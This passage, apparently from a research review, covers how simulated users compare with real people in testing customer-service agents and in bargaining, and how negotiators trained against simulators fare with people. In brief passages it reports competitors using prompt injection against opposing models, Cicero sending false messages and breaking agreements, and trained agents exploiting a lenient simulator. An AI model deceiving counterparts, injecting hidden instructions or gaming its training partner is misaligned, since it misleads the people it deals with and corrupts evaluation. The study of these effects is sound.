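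That last figure is a reason not to treat the human score as the truth. A paid participant can fail by forgetting a line of the script, such as the request to try the cheapest versions before cancelling, whereas real customers have no script. Some of the shortfall with people may therefore come from the role-play. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this by having GPT-5 screen out conversations in which the participant played the part badly. On 51 conversations that a researcher had also checked, 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted were good, but it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Such screening may also remove some of the careless behaviour that real customers show.

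### A realism index, and prompts that failed to improve it

To compare all 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100, which is the simple average of six scores. Four of the scores describe behaviour: style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour, they took twice the smaller of the human and simulated rates, divided it by the sum of the two, and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48, and its use of short messages scores about 7. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

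The three groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. But a simulator's score is a poor guide to how well it predicts an agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error but scored only 60.3, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with a calibration error of 17.2 points. Much of the index depends on counts of particular words and punctuation, and a simulator can differ from real customers in these without making the agent's task any easier.

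A simulator that is too polite and too forthcoming might be corrected by changing its prompt. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. They tested this prompt on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
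| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| Realism index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The first two rows improved and the rest got worse. The simulator expressed too much uncertainty and, despite the instruction to show frustration, less emotion than before. This was one prompt on one small model, so a better prompt may exist. Calibration error rose by 11 points even though the simulated customer became more human in the ways that are easiest to notice, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the prompt had worked.

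### Which customers the simulator represents

The agent's success rate with real people depends on who they are. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants in the United States who said they mostly used Standard American English, and Black participants there who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference was still statistically significant after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

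The simulated average on these tasks was 50%, which almost matched the first group's average but was more than ten points above the second's. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. No single simulated score could have matched both groups, so a claim that score levels transfer has to specify a population.

It isn't clear that dialect itself caused the gap. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and were polite about equally often. They differed most in how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item. This happened in 25.2% of conversations in the first group and 39.0% in the second. Participants reported their own dialect, and the study design doesn't separate dialect from race. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among participants aged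 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria.

Giving the simulator a matching identity didn't reliably help. Adding a typical local first name and a home city to the prompt lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed it for Nigerians. These changes also rest on five runs per task, so some may be noise.

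### When the score and the customer disagree

All these success rates come from the database check, whose result often differs from the customer's judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' study, customers judged the conversation successful in 70.6% of cases that scored 0 on the check, slightly more than the 67% of cases that scored 1. Combined with the check's 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that customers considered about 68% of all conversations successful. The two overall rates are close, but the check's result and the customer's judgment differed in about 47% of individual conversations.

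Correct refusals probably explain some of this. One of the survey's answers was that the task had failed because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with that answer scored 1, since the agent had done its job even though the customer didn't get the refund. In other cases the customer may be wrong. Someone who receives a refund that the policy forbids will be pleased, and someone who can't see the database may not know that the agent exchanged the wrong lamp. So the customer's verdict can't replace the database check, but it does contain information that the check lacks. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again had almost the same distribution in conversations that scored 0 as in those that scored 1.

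Having a language model fill in the customer survey is cheaper than asking customers. When GPT-5.1 did this for the human conversations, it rated the experience too highly. On whether the agent seemed human-like (no, partially or yes), its answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than the participants', more than half of the scale. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than the participants'.

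A better model might not solve this, because the transcript doesn't contain all the evidence of how a customer felt. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at every turn. A language model and human outsiders then rated satisfaction from the transcripts. On Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, the model's agreement with the participants was 0.165 and the outsiders' was 0.155. The model and the outsiders agreed with each other much more, at 0.579. Both were apparently judging by how satisfied customers usually sound, which doesn't always match how a particular customer feels.

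### Reacting to a bad agent

A simulator that predicts one agent's score may still fail to distinguish good agents from bad ones. If simulated customers stay cheerful whatever happens, bad agents will look nearly as good as good ones. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched a degraded catalogue. Participants' average satisfaction fell from 0.38 with the good recommender to 0.23 with the bad one, and their frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16.

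The researchers then compared three simulators. One role-played, one was shown three similar human conversations from the dataset before each message, and one was fine-tuned on the dataset. In the main test, the second and third had data only from conversations with the good recommender but talked to the bad one. Both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The role-playing simulator largely failed to adapt, and Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as remaining unnaturally polite and patient.

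All three simulators could be told apart from real customers. A classifier trained to separate human from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and a simple one that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Two of the simulators still reacted to bad service in the same direction as real customers, which matters more for comparing agents than natural wording does.

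The fine-tuned simulator's good result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned simulators did badly on τ-bench. The training data may explain the difference. Meshi and colleagues trained their simulator on people doing the same kind of shopping through the same interface, whereas the four models on τ-bench had learned from other material and had trouble following the scripts. Zhou and colleagues kept their human conversations out of training so that they could use them for testing.

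The test covers only one kind of bad agent, and a language model rated the simulated customers' frustration, so those ratings have the weaknesses described above. The test also does not examine training agents with simulated customers. Meshi and Goldman say it is an open question how realistic a simulator must be for an agent to learn usefully from it. Answering that question requires experiments that train agents against different simulators.

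### Ranking several agents

Neither τ-bench study can show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated some simulations with an agent built on Gemini-3.1-Pro, and the order of five simulators on the paper's index stayed largely the same. But no people talked to that agent, so its success rate with real customers is unknown.

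The best evidence on ranking comes from outside customer service. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 online workers got help from nine language models with a maths problem or with writing a document. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants and rated the assistants itself. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and compared how the human and simulated ratings ordered the groups. With a plain prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents.

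It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the individual user. For maths, the most useful profile described how long the student's messages were, how often they asked for clarification, and how they gave feedback. With this profile, the average simulated message in maths shrank from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real people. Documents required a fuller profile that included background knowledge and preferences. However, the more traits a profile listed, the less consistently the simulator followed those about interaction.

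There are three reasons to expect lower correlations in ordinary use. First, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator was meant to replace, so a student's curt feedback to a poor tutor could end up in the profile and reveal the tutor's quality. A developer with a new agent has no such conversations. Second, the 27 groups mix assistants with difficulty levels, so the correlation for maths partly reflects how hard the problems were, the weakness Viola pointed out. Third, in the writing task, people gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings and rated the other two, both small Phi-3 models, lower. A simulator could do well there mainly by separating those two from the rest.

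Results also vary between real people. In 35.3% of cases where two of Dou and colleagues' participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. A fair comparison of agents therefore needs many human conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This works well for large differences, but detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two agents that succeed about 60% of the time would take roughly 1,500 human conversations with each. At the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid per maths conversation, that would cost about $16,000. This cost is one reason to combine a small human sample with the simulated results statistically.

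## Bargaining: how language models and people differ as counterparts

A customer in the airline and shop tasks usually wants the agent to succeed, but in bargaining, much of what one party gains comes out of the other's share. An agent's score therefore depends directly on how much its counterpart demands, concedes and refuses. Several recent studies compare people with language models not trained to bargain, so any differences they find are present before training against a model begins.

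### Equal totals from different offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as two green chips for three blue ones, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to trade. After nine proposals, each player's score is the increase in the value of their chips. Participants played two games and received their score from one of them in cash. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups consisting only of copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, so people and models never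 played together.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed trades that would profit themselves, usually asking for about as many chips as they offered, and the other players often declined. The models tended to propose trades that brought them little gain or even a loss, sometimes offering five chips for one, and the other models usually accepted. GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips early and then lack the ones it needed for a better trade.

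The total doesn't show this difference because a price only moves money between players. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, moving it from the first to the second creates a gain of $0.70, whether the buyer pays $0.30 or $0.80. In a group of identical models, each player also receives about as much generosity as it gives, so the average score per player looks normal. An agent trained in such a group could raise its own score by still accepting generous offers but no longer making them. Hard bargaining can also work in this game. Qian and colleagues wrote a program that estimated the other players' values and asked for more chips than it offered. Groups of its copies reached 74–80% of the possible gain, even though they often declined one another's proposals.

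The experiment can't show how such an agent would do with people. The models accepted most proposals, but most of the proposals they received were generous, and people might have accepted those too. Testing whether models are more lenient than people requires a game in which both respond to similar offers.

### What a refusal costs

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing how people bargain with each other and with GPT-5.4. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a division. The second player can accept it or make a counteroffer, which the first player can accept or answer with a final offer. Each new stage cuts the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%. A third of the participants played each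 other, and the rest played the model in one of two conditions.

In the condition where the model's points went to nobody, GPT-5.4 resembled people in how often it accepted opening offers, but not in the counteroffers it made. It accepted 84.6% of people's opening offers, and people accepted 86.2% of its offers. When GPT-5.4 refused, its counteroffers gave the first player 58 points on average, while people who refused GPT-5.4 offered it only 19. After the discount, these counteroffers were worth about 35 and 12 points to the first player.

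That difference would matter in training. Suppose an agent playing first can always keep 60 points and is considering a demand for 70, which the second player accepts with probability p. If the agent takes any counteroffer that follows a refusal, the higher demand pays off with GPT-5.4 when

70p + 35(1 − p) > 60

or when p is above 71%. With people, 12 replaces 35, and p must be above 83%. An agent trained against GPT-5.4 could therefore learn to take risks that lose points with people, even if both refuse equally often. The averages come from only 20 counteroffers by the model and 18 by people, so the thresholds are rough.

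### Splitting the price of a house

When price is the only issue, the settlement shows who conceded. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used negotiations between people over the sale of a house, which Heddaya and colleagues had collected for a 2023 study. The asking price was $240,000. The seller had a private minimum of $225,000 and the buyer a private maximum of $235,000, so any deal between those limits divided a gain of $10,000. The researchers then had four small OpenAI models negotiate the same sale. Two copies of each model played buyer and seller 100 times.

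To describe the timing of concessions, they fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, where b sets how far the offers move, a sets how abruptly they move, and c sets when they move. Most of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, the rigidity index 1 − 1.32/(|a|T) is the share of the negotiation outside that window. It is close to 1 for a negotiator who holds firm and then concedes in a short burst, and close to 0 for one who concedes steadily.

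| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's share of the gain | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically split the gain equally, while two of the models typically gave all of it to the buyer. The prices were almost the same when the parties could exchange only numbers. GPT-4o-mini's sellers were about as rigid as human sellers but ended up with none of the gain, so human-like timing does not guarantee a human-like price.

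The parameter d is the middle of the fitted curve, though Shah and colleagues call it the anchor and treat it as the opening position. For all four models, the buyers' median anchor was $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. For people, the median was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. Human offers therefore centred on an equal split, and model buyers' offers centred on the seller's limit. These values can't literally be first offers, since a buyer who opened above the seller's price would have a deal at once, so they don't measure how aggressively either side opened.

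Prices were low partly because several models playing the seller revealed their minimum price early, against instructions. The prompts may also have lowered prices. In further scenarios that varied each side's bargaining power, the buyer's prompt gave a target price of $225,000. If the buyer's prompt in the main comparison included the same target, the model buyers may just have been following instructions.

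In those further scenarios, prices depended more on the model than on which side had the advantage. With a full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's median was at or near $235,000 in all six, even when the buyer had other houses to choose from and the seller had no special advantage. An agent learning to sell would therefore come to expect nearly the whole gain if it practiced with GPT-4.1-nano, but none of it if it practiced with GPT-4o-mini.

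Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they still differ in how they divide the gain from a deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the companies' flagship models never did. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The study had no human negotiators, so it can't show which of these splits is closest to what people would agree to.

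### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students in MBA negotiation courses at an elite American business school negotiate with a model. In the first exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, with only the price to settle. In some sessions, extra prompts helped GPT-5 track the negotiation and plan each round. The students completed 89 sessions, and the main analysis used 68 of them, balanced by version of the agent and by who spoke first. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gain on average. Its advantage was statistically significant both with and without the planning prompts, and the two versions did not differ significantly.

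The second exercise was a take-home assignment in which students negotiated a job contract with several terms against GPT-5, and they had just received coaching for it. GPT-5 always had the planning prompts, and the roles of recruiter and candidate were assigned at random. In the 40 sessions analysed, out of 55 completed, students took 53.8% of the gain, which was not significantly different from an equal split (p = 0.27).

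The coaching may not explain the students' better result, because the task, the setting and the assignment of roles also changed. In the property exercise, students always played the seller and no pairs of students negotiated the same sale, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from playing the buyer. Zhu and colleagues ranked 13 models by having them negotiate against one another, but only GPT-5 faced the students, so the student sessions can't show whether that ranking would hold with people.

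A third exercise, also about a job offer, compared pairs of students with pairs of identical models. The two sides could increase their joint gain by trading concessions on terms that mattered more to one than to the other. On average, the 23 student pairs achieved 87.4% of the maximum joint gain. Without planning prompts, GPT-5 pairs achieved 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75.4%. So an agent practising with GPT-5 would have a partner that finds good trades more reliably than a typical business student, while an agent practising with Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to find more of them itself.

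### Knowing that the other side is a machine

People may also treat a counterpart differently just because they believe it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated this effect by having people play every part. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third. Each player saw their opponents labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label.

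The analysis covered 2,234 people. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled human. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposal gave the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled AI earned less mostly because they got worse terms, and partly because they were left out of deals. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds, and it was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. The researchers excluded participants who couldn't recall their opponents' labels, so the effect may be weaker among customers who overlook a notice that they are talking to an AI.

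In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. But they accepted offers below half at similar rates, 85.3% from people and 86.0% from GPT-5.4. When the model's earnings could determine another participant's pay, acceptance of its below-half offers rose to 97.6%, but people's offers to the model did not reliably increase.

The evidence that people offer less to machines is fairly good, but the evidence on whether they also refuse machines' offers more often is inconsistent. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues studied a game with a single offer, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Their participants generally didn't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. In a 2025 study summarised by Fu and colleagues, Borthakur and colleagues repeated the game over several rounds and found that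 people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from a person. In *For What It's Worth*, an experiment with 480 participants, many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when it cost them money.

An experiment that lets participants believe they are bargaining with a person probably overstates what they would offer an openly artificial agent. In the two experiments that measured opening offers, people's offers to an AI were about 8% and 28% lower than their offers to a person. Simulators fine-tuned on recordings of people bargaining with each other have the same problem, because they learn how people treat people. Comparisons between agents can still hold if the penalty is the same for all of them. But if people are especially quick to refuse a bad offer from a machine, as Borthakur and colleagues found, the toughest agents would lose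 the most.

Models also respond to what they are told about the other side. Araujo and Uhlig (*How does AI distribute the pie?*, 2026) found that models making offers in the single-offer game gave up a large share of the total payoff, and even more when the responder was human. A simulated bargainer's generosity may therefore depend on whether its prompt describes the other side as a person or a machine.

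### How far models can stand in for people

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence "mixed" on how closely negotiations among people, among models and between the two resemble one another. They cite Ozkes and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang, in which human retailers negotiated with model suppliers, as evidence of strong connections. Fu and colleagues report that most of Chen and Huang's results resembled those between people, except that the model suppliers got higher prices when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only formal offers. Vaccaro and Curhan cite Fu and colleagues as evidence of important differences, along with *Talking terms*, in which Kirshner, Pan and Wu compared models' results in supply-contract negotiations with earlier human results.

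The studies fall only loosely into two camps. Qian and colleagues found that models and people reached similar total gains but made very different offers. Kirshner and colleagues found that models generally bargained like people but agreed more readily, which made the deals more efficient but potentially less equal. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare, because models and people often come close on total gain but differ more in the offers they make and how they divide the gain.

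The best argument for learning from negotiations between models is their scale and control. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition whose participants wrote prompts for AI agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Vaccaro and Curhan report that warmer agents did better on all the main measures, and that dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Researchers have long debated these two traits in human negotiation, but people can't keep their warmth at a precise level through thousands of conversations. Even an inaccurate model counterpart might rank warm and cold agents correctly. Vaccaro and Curhan would treat results from models as "informative rather than interchangeable" with human ones and use smaller human samples to correct them.

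Models trained to be agreeable may reward warmth more than people do, which could reverse the ranking of warmer and colder negotiators when the counterpart is a person. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 2019 experiment by Jeong and colleagues in which communicating warmly was counterproductive for people haggling over a fixed gain. The tasks differed, so this doesn't strictly conflict with the competition's result. Some competitors also used prompt injection, which hides instructions to the opposing model in an ordinary message. An agent could learn this trick in training against a model, but it would be useless against a person.

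Vaccaro and Curhan consider it an advantage that AI agents keep their assigned personality even when the other side is hostile. That helps a researcher who wants to vary one thing at a time, but a training partner should change its behaviour in the ways people do. When GPT-5.4 played first in the condition where its points went to nobody, its opening offer was exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds. An agent trained as the second player against it would get almost no practice responding to any other offer.

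## Negotiators trained against simulated partners and then tested with people

Only a few research teams have trained a negotiator against a simulator and then let people bargain with it. Three of them used the same game, in which players divide books, hats and balls, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

### Learning from an imitator of human players

Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the players in 5,808 human dialogues. One copy of the network served as the simulator and a second became the agent. Only the agent kept learning, because when both copies learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language.

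After each simulated negotiation, the algorithm gave every word that the agent had written a credit of

γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue in words, t is the word's position and γ is 0.95. A word 20 places before the end therefore got 36% as much credit as the last word. Training lasted 4,086 simulated negotiations. After every four updates of this kind, the researchers ran an ordinary update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's language natural.

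The researchers also tried planning. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five possible continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the message with the highest average score. They tested the imitator and the agent trained with reinforcement learning, each with and without planning. All four negotiated with the simulator and with online workers, who were told that their partner was a person.

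| Agent | Points with the simulator | Deals with the simulator | Points with people | Deals with people | Points per completed deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Trained | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitator with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Trained with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the simulator by 1.7 points and lowered its score with people by 0.4. Among the agents that planned, it raised the score with the simulator by 1.0 and lowered the score with people by 0.6. The published results have no margins of error, so the losses with people could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gains carried over to people.

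### What happens when failed deals count

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless concluded that agents trained with reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". This is true only of the last column, which leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal. Leaving them out favours a stubborn agent, because the negotiations it causes to fail don't lower its average. The trained agent with planning averaged 8.0 points per deal but reached a deal in 57% of negotiations. It needed 59% to match the plain imitator's average of 4.7 points across all negotiations, and 65% to match the imitator with planning.

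This agent outscored its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2, mainly because those partners did so badly. People who bargained with the plain imitator had earned 5.8. Failed deals also explain most of the gap between the agent's scores with the simulator and with people. If people had agreed as often as the simulator did, the agent would have averaged about 7.6 points.

The transcripts show that the trained and planning agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the simulator than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than agree. The agent that combined training with planning also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that because such openings usually come just before the end of the human dialogues, the model had learned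 that offers beginning this way rarely meet further resistance.

In *The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game*, Laroche (2017) took these results as a sign that negotiation skills are hard to transfer from simulated users to real ones, even when the simulator was trained on human data.

Planning without reinforcement learning did improve results with people by half a point, even though it used the same flawed model of the partner. A likely reason is that all ten candidate messages came from the imitator, so the planner could choose only messages that a person might plausibly have written. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could move the agent further from human behaviour with each update.

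### Separating the strategy from the wording

People may have refused to deal with the trained agents just because their messages were strange. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) helps to test this with two kinds of agent. One kind wrote its messages word by word, as in the 2017 study. The other first chose a move, such as proposing a price of $50, and a separate component then found a human sentence to express it. Reinforcement learning changed only the second kind's choice of moves, so its sentences stayed natural. Each agent trained for 5,000 dialogues against a fixed imitator and then played the items game with online workers, who rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable person.

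| Player | Points with people | Deals | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitator, word by word | 4.7 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Imitator, by moves | 5.2 | 67% | 3.2 |
| Trained, word by word | 2.9 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Trained, by moves | 3.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Imitator with hand-written concession rules | 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |

The agent that chose moves was easier to talk to than the one that wrote word by word, but people still failed to reach a deal with it more than 60% of the time, so its strategy must have been at fault. Both trained agents had learned to insist on one offer. He et al. explain that the imitator often gives in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed with a partner who won't compromise at all. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, the trained agents took almost 9 of the 10 points.

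Reinforcement learning worsened results far more here than in the 2017 study, where the trained agent still reached a deal with 67% of people. When He and colleagues retrained the word-by-word agent, they left out the regular updates on human dialogues, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies also used different groups of workers.

In a second experiment, a buyer and a seller haggled over items advertised on Craigslist. A score of 1 meant getting one's target price, and 0 meant settling halfway between the two targets. The trained agents averaged 1.00, but those trained word by word closed only 31% of deals and those trained by moves only 22%, so the averages must leave out failed deals. During training, a failed deal had scored −1. If failures are counted that way, the agents trained word by word average −0.38, slightly better than the −0.49 of the corresponding imitators,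 while those trained by moves average −0.56, much worse than their imitators' −0.11. A hand-written rule that always proposed splitting the difference did better than all of them, at −0.08.

The highest-scoring agent in the items game was one that He and colleagues trained to make the two players' scores equal. The version that wrote word by word earned 5.7 points and reached a deal 79% of the time. But the version that chose moves earned only 4.2 points, so rewarding fairness wasn't a reliable remedy either.

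### A tougher training partner

Chawla and colleagues traced the agent's stubbornness to the imitator, which had learned mostly from successful negotiations and so agreed even to bad deals. In one simulated negotiation, it accepted a division that gave it 0 points and the agent 8. An agent trained only against this partner does not need to concede. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating the same demands.

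The researchers tried two remedies, alone and together. The first changed the reward. A selfish agent's reward was its own points, x, while a fair agent's was x − 0.75 · |x − y|, where y is the partner's points. The fair agent's reward is 2 if it gets 8 points and its partner gets 0, and 5 if each gets 5.

The second remedy was to change the training partner. The researchers trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitator, then used these agents as partners for further training. A negotiation that reached 20 messages failed and gave both sides nothing, so an agent facing an uncompromising partner had to concede something or score zero. Combining two rewards with three partners produced six agents, each of which had about 100 conversations with people.

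| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |

The first row shows the standard procedure. With a tougher partner in training, walkaways fell from 19 of 96 negotiations to 10 of 103. The differences among the three selfish agents were statistically significant (p = 0.02). This took no new human data, since the tougher partner was also produced by simulation.

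The agents' own points did not differ significantly. Training against the tougher partner seems to have gained the selfish agent 0.32 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.48, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.3. With failed deals left out, the standard agent scored higher, at 6.96 points to 6.54. The agent trained against the tougher partner apparently accepted slightly less per deal but closed more deals. The people it bargained with benefited most, earning about 1.5 points more.

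Chawla and colleagues single out the selfish agent trained against the selfish partner as the best, partly because it produced the highest combined score. But the fair agent trained against the original imitator did about as well for itself and had half as many walkaways. The imitator gave in as easily as before, but the fair reward left the agent little to gain from exploiting it. So a developer who can't build a better simulator may still be able to choose a reward that makes the simulator's weakness less harmful.

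Human partners also varied a good deal between studies. With standard training, 33% of negotiations ended without a deal in the 2017 study and 20% in this one. Workers in the 2017 study could earn a bonus of at most five cents, while workers in this one could win a lottery prize that depended on their performance and effort, which may have made them less willing to walk away.

### Successes in Catan and Diplomacy

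Results from two board games are more encouraging. In Settlers of Catan, players collect and trade resources such as wood and wheat to build settlements. *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon, describes an agent that learned when to offer, accept and refuse trades. The agent won 53% of four-player games against three rule-based programs, compared with 27% for an agent that imitated human traders.

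Keizer and colleagues followed this up with human opponents in 2017. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes how they measured win rates and victory points separately for people and agents. They found that a negotiation strategy trained with reinforcement learning won more often against people than earlier rule-based and imitation-based strategies, so training can transfer in negotiation. But a Catan player whose trade is refused loses only an opportunity and can ask someone else or carry on without the trade, while one refusal in the items game can wipe out the whole score. The Catan agents also used ready-made phrases, which left less room for odd language.

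Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move their armies all at once. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Its designers combined a language model trained on human games with a planning program, and they penalised plans that strayed too far from what people would do. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected value, the planner chooses a with probability proportional to

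τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The larger λ is, the closer the agent stays to human habits and the less expected value drives its choices. Suppose people demand 6 of 10 points 30% of the time and 9 points 1% of the time, and these demands earn an average of 5.4 and 8.1 points against a lenient simulator. With λ at 3, the agent is about 12 times as likely to demand 6 as 9. With λ at 0.5, it is about 7 times as likely to demand 9 as 6. The penalty limits how far the agent can exploit the simulator's error but doesn't correct it.

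Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, which the researchers attribute to its strategy, because it had difficulty persuading or deceiving people. It did send false messages, though. *AI Deception* (2023) documents agreements it broke and a case where it explained a ten-minute outage with a story about a girlfriend. Cicero is therefore good evidence for keeping a trained strategy close to human play, but weak evidence that simulated practice teaches an agent to persuade people.

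### Language models trained on verified surplus

In 2026 researchers returned to training negotiators, now with large language models and with rewards that a program can calculate from the final price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on the open model Qwen3-30B. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and they haggled over 802 products from Amazon. If the buyer has a budget B, the seller has a cost C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

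R = (B − P) / |B − C|

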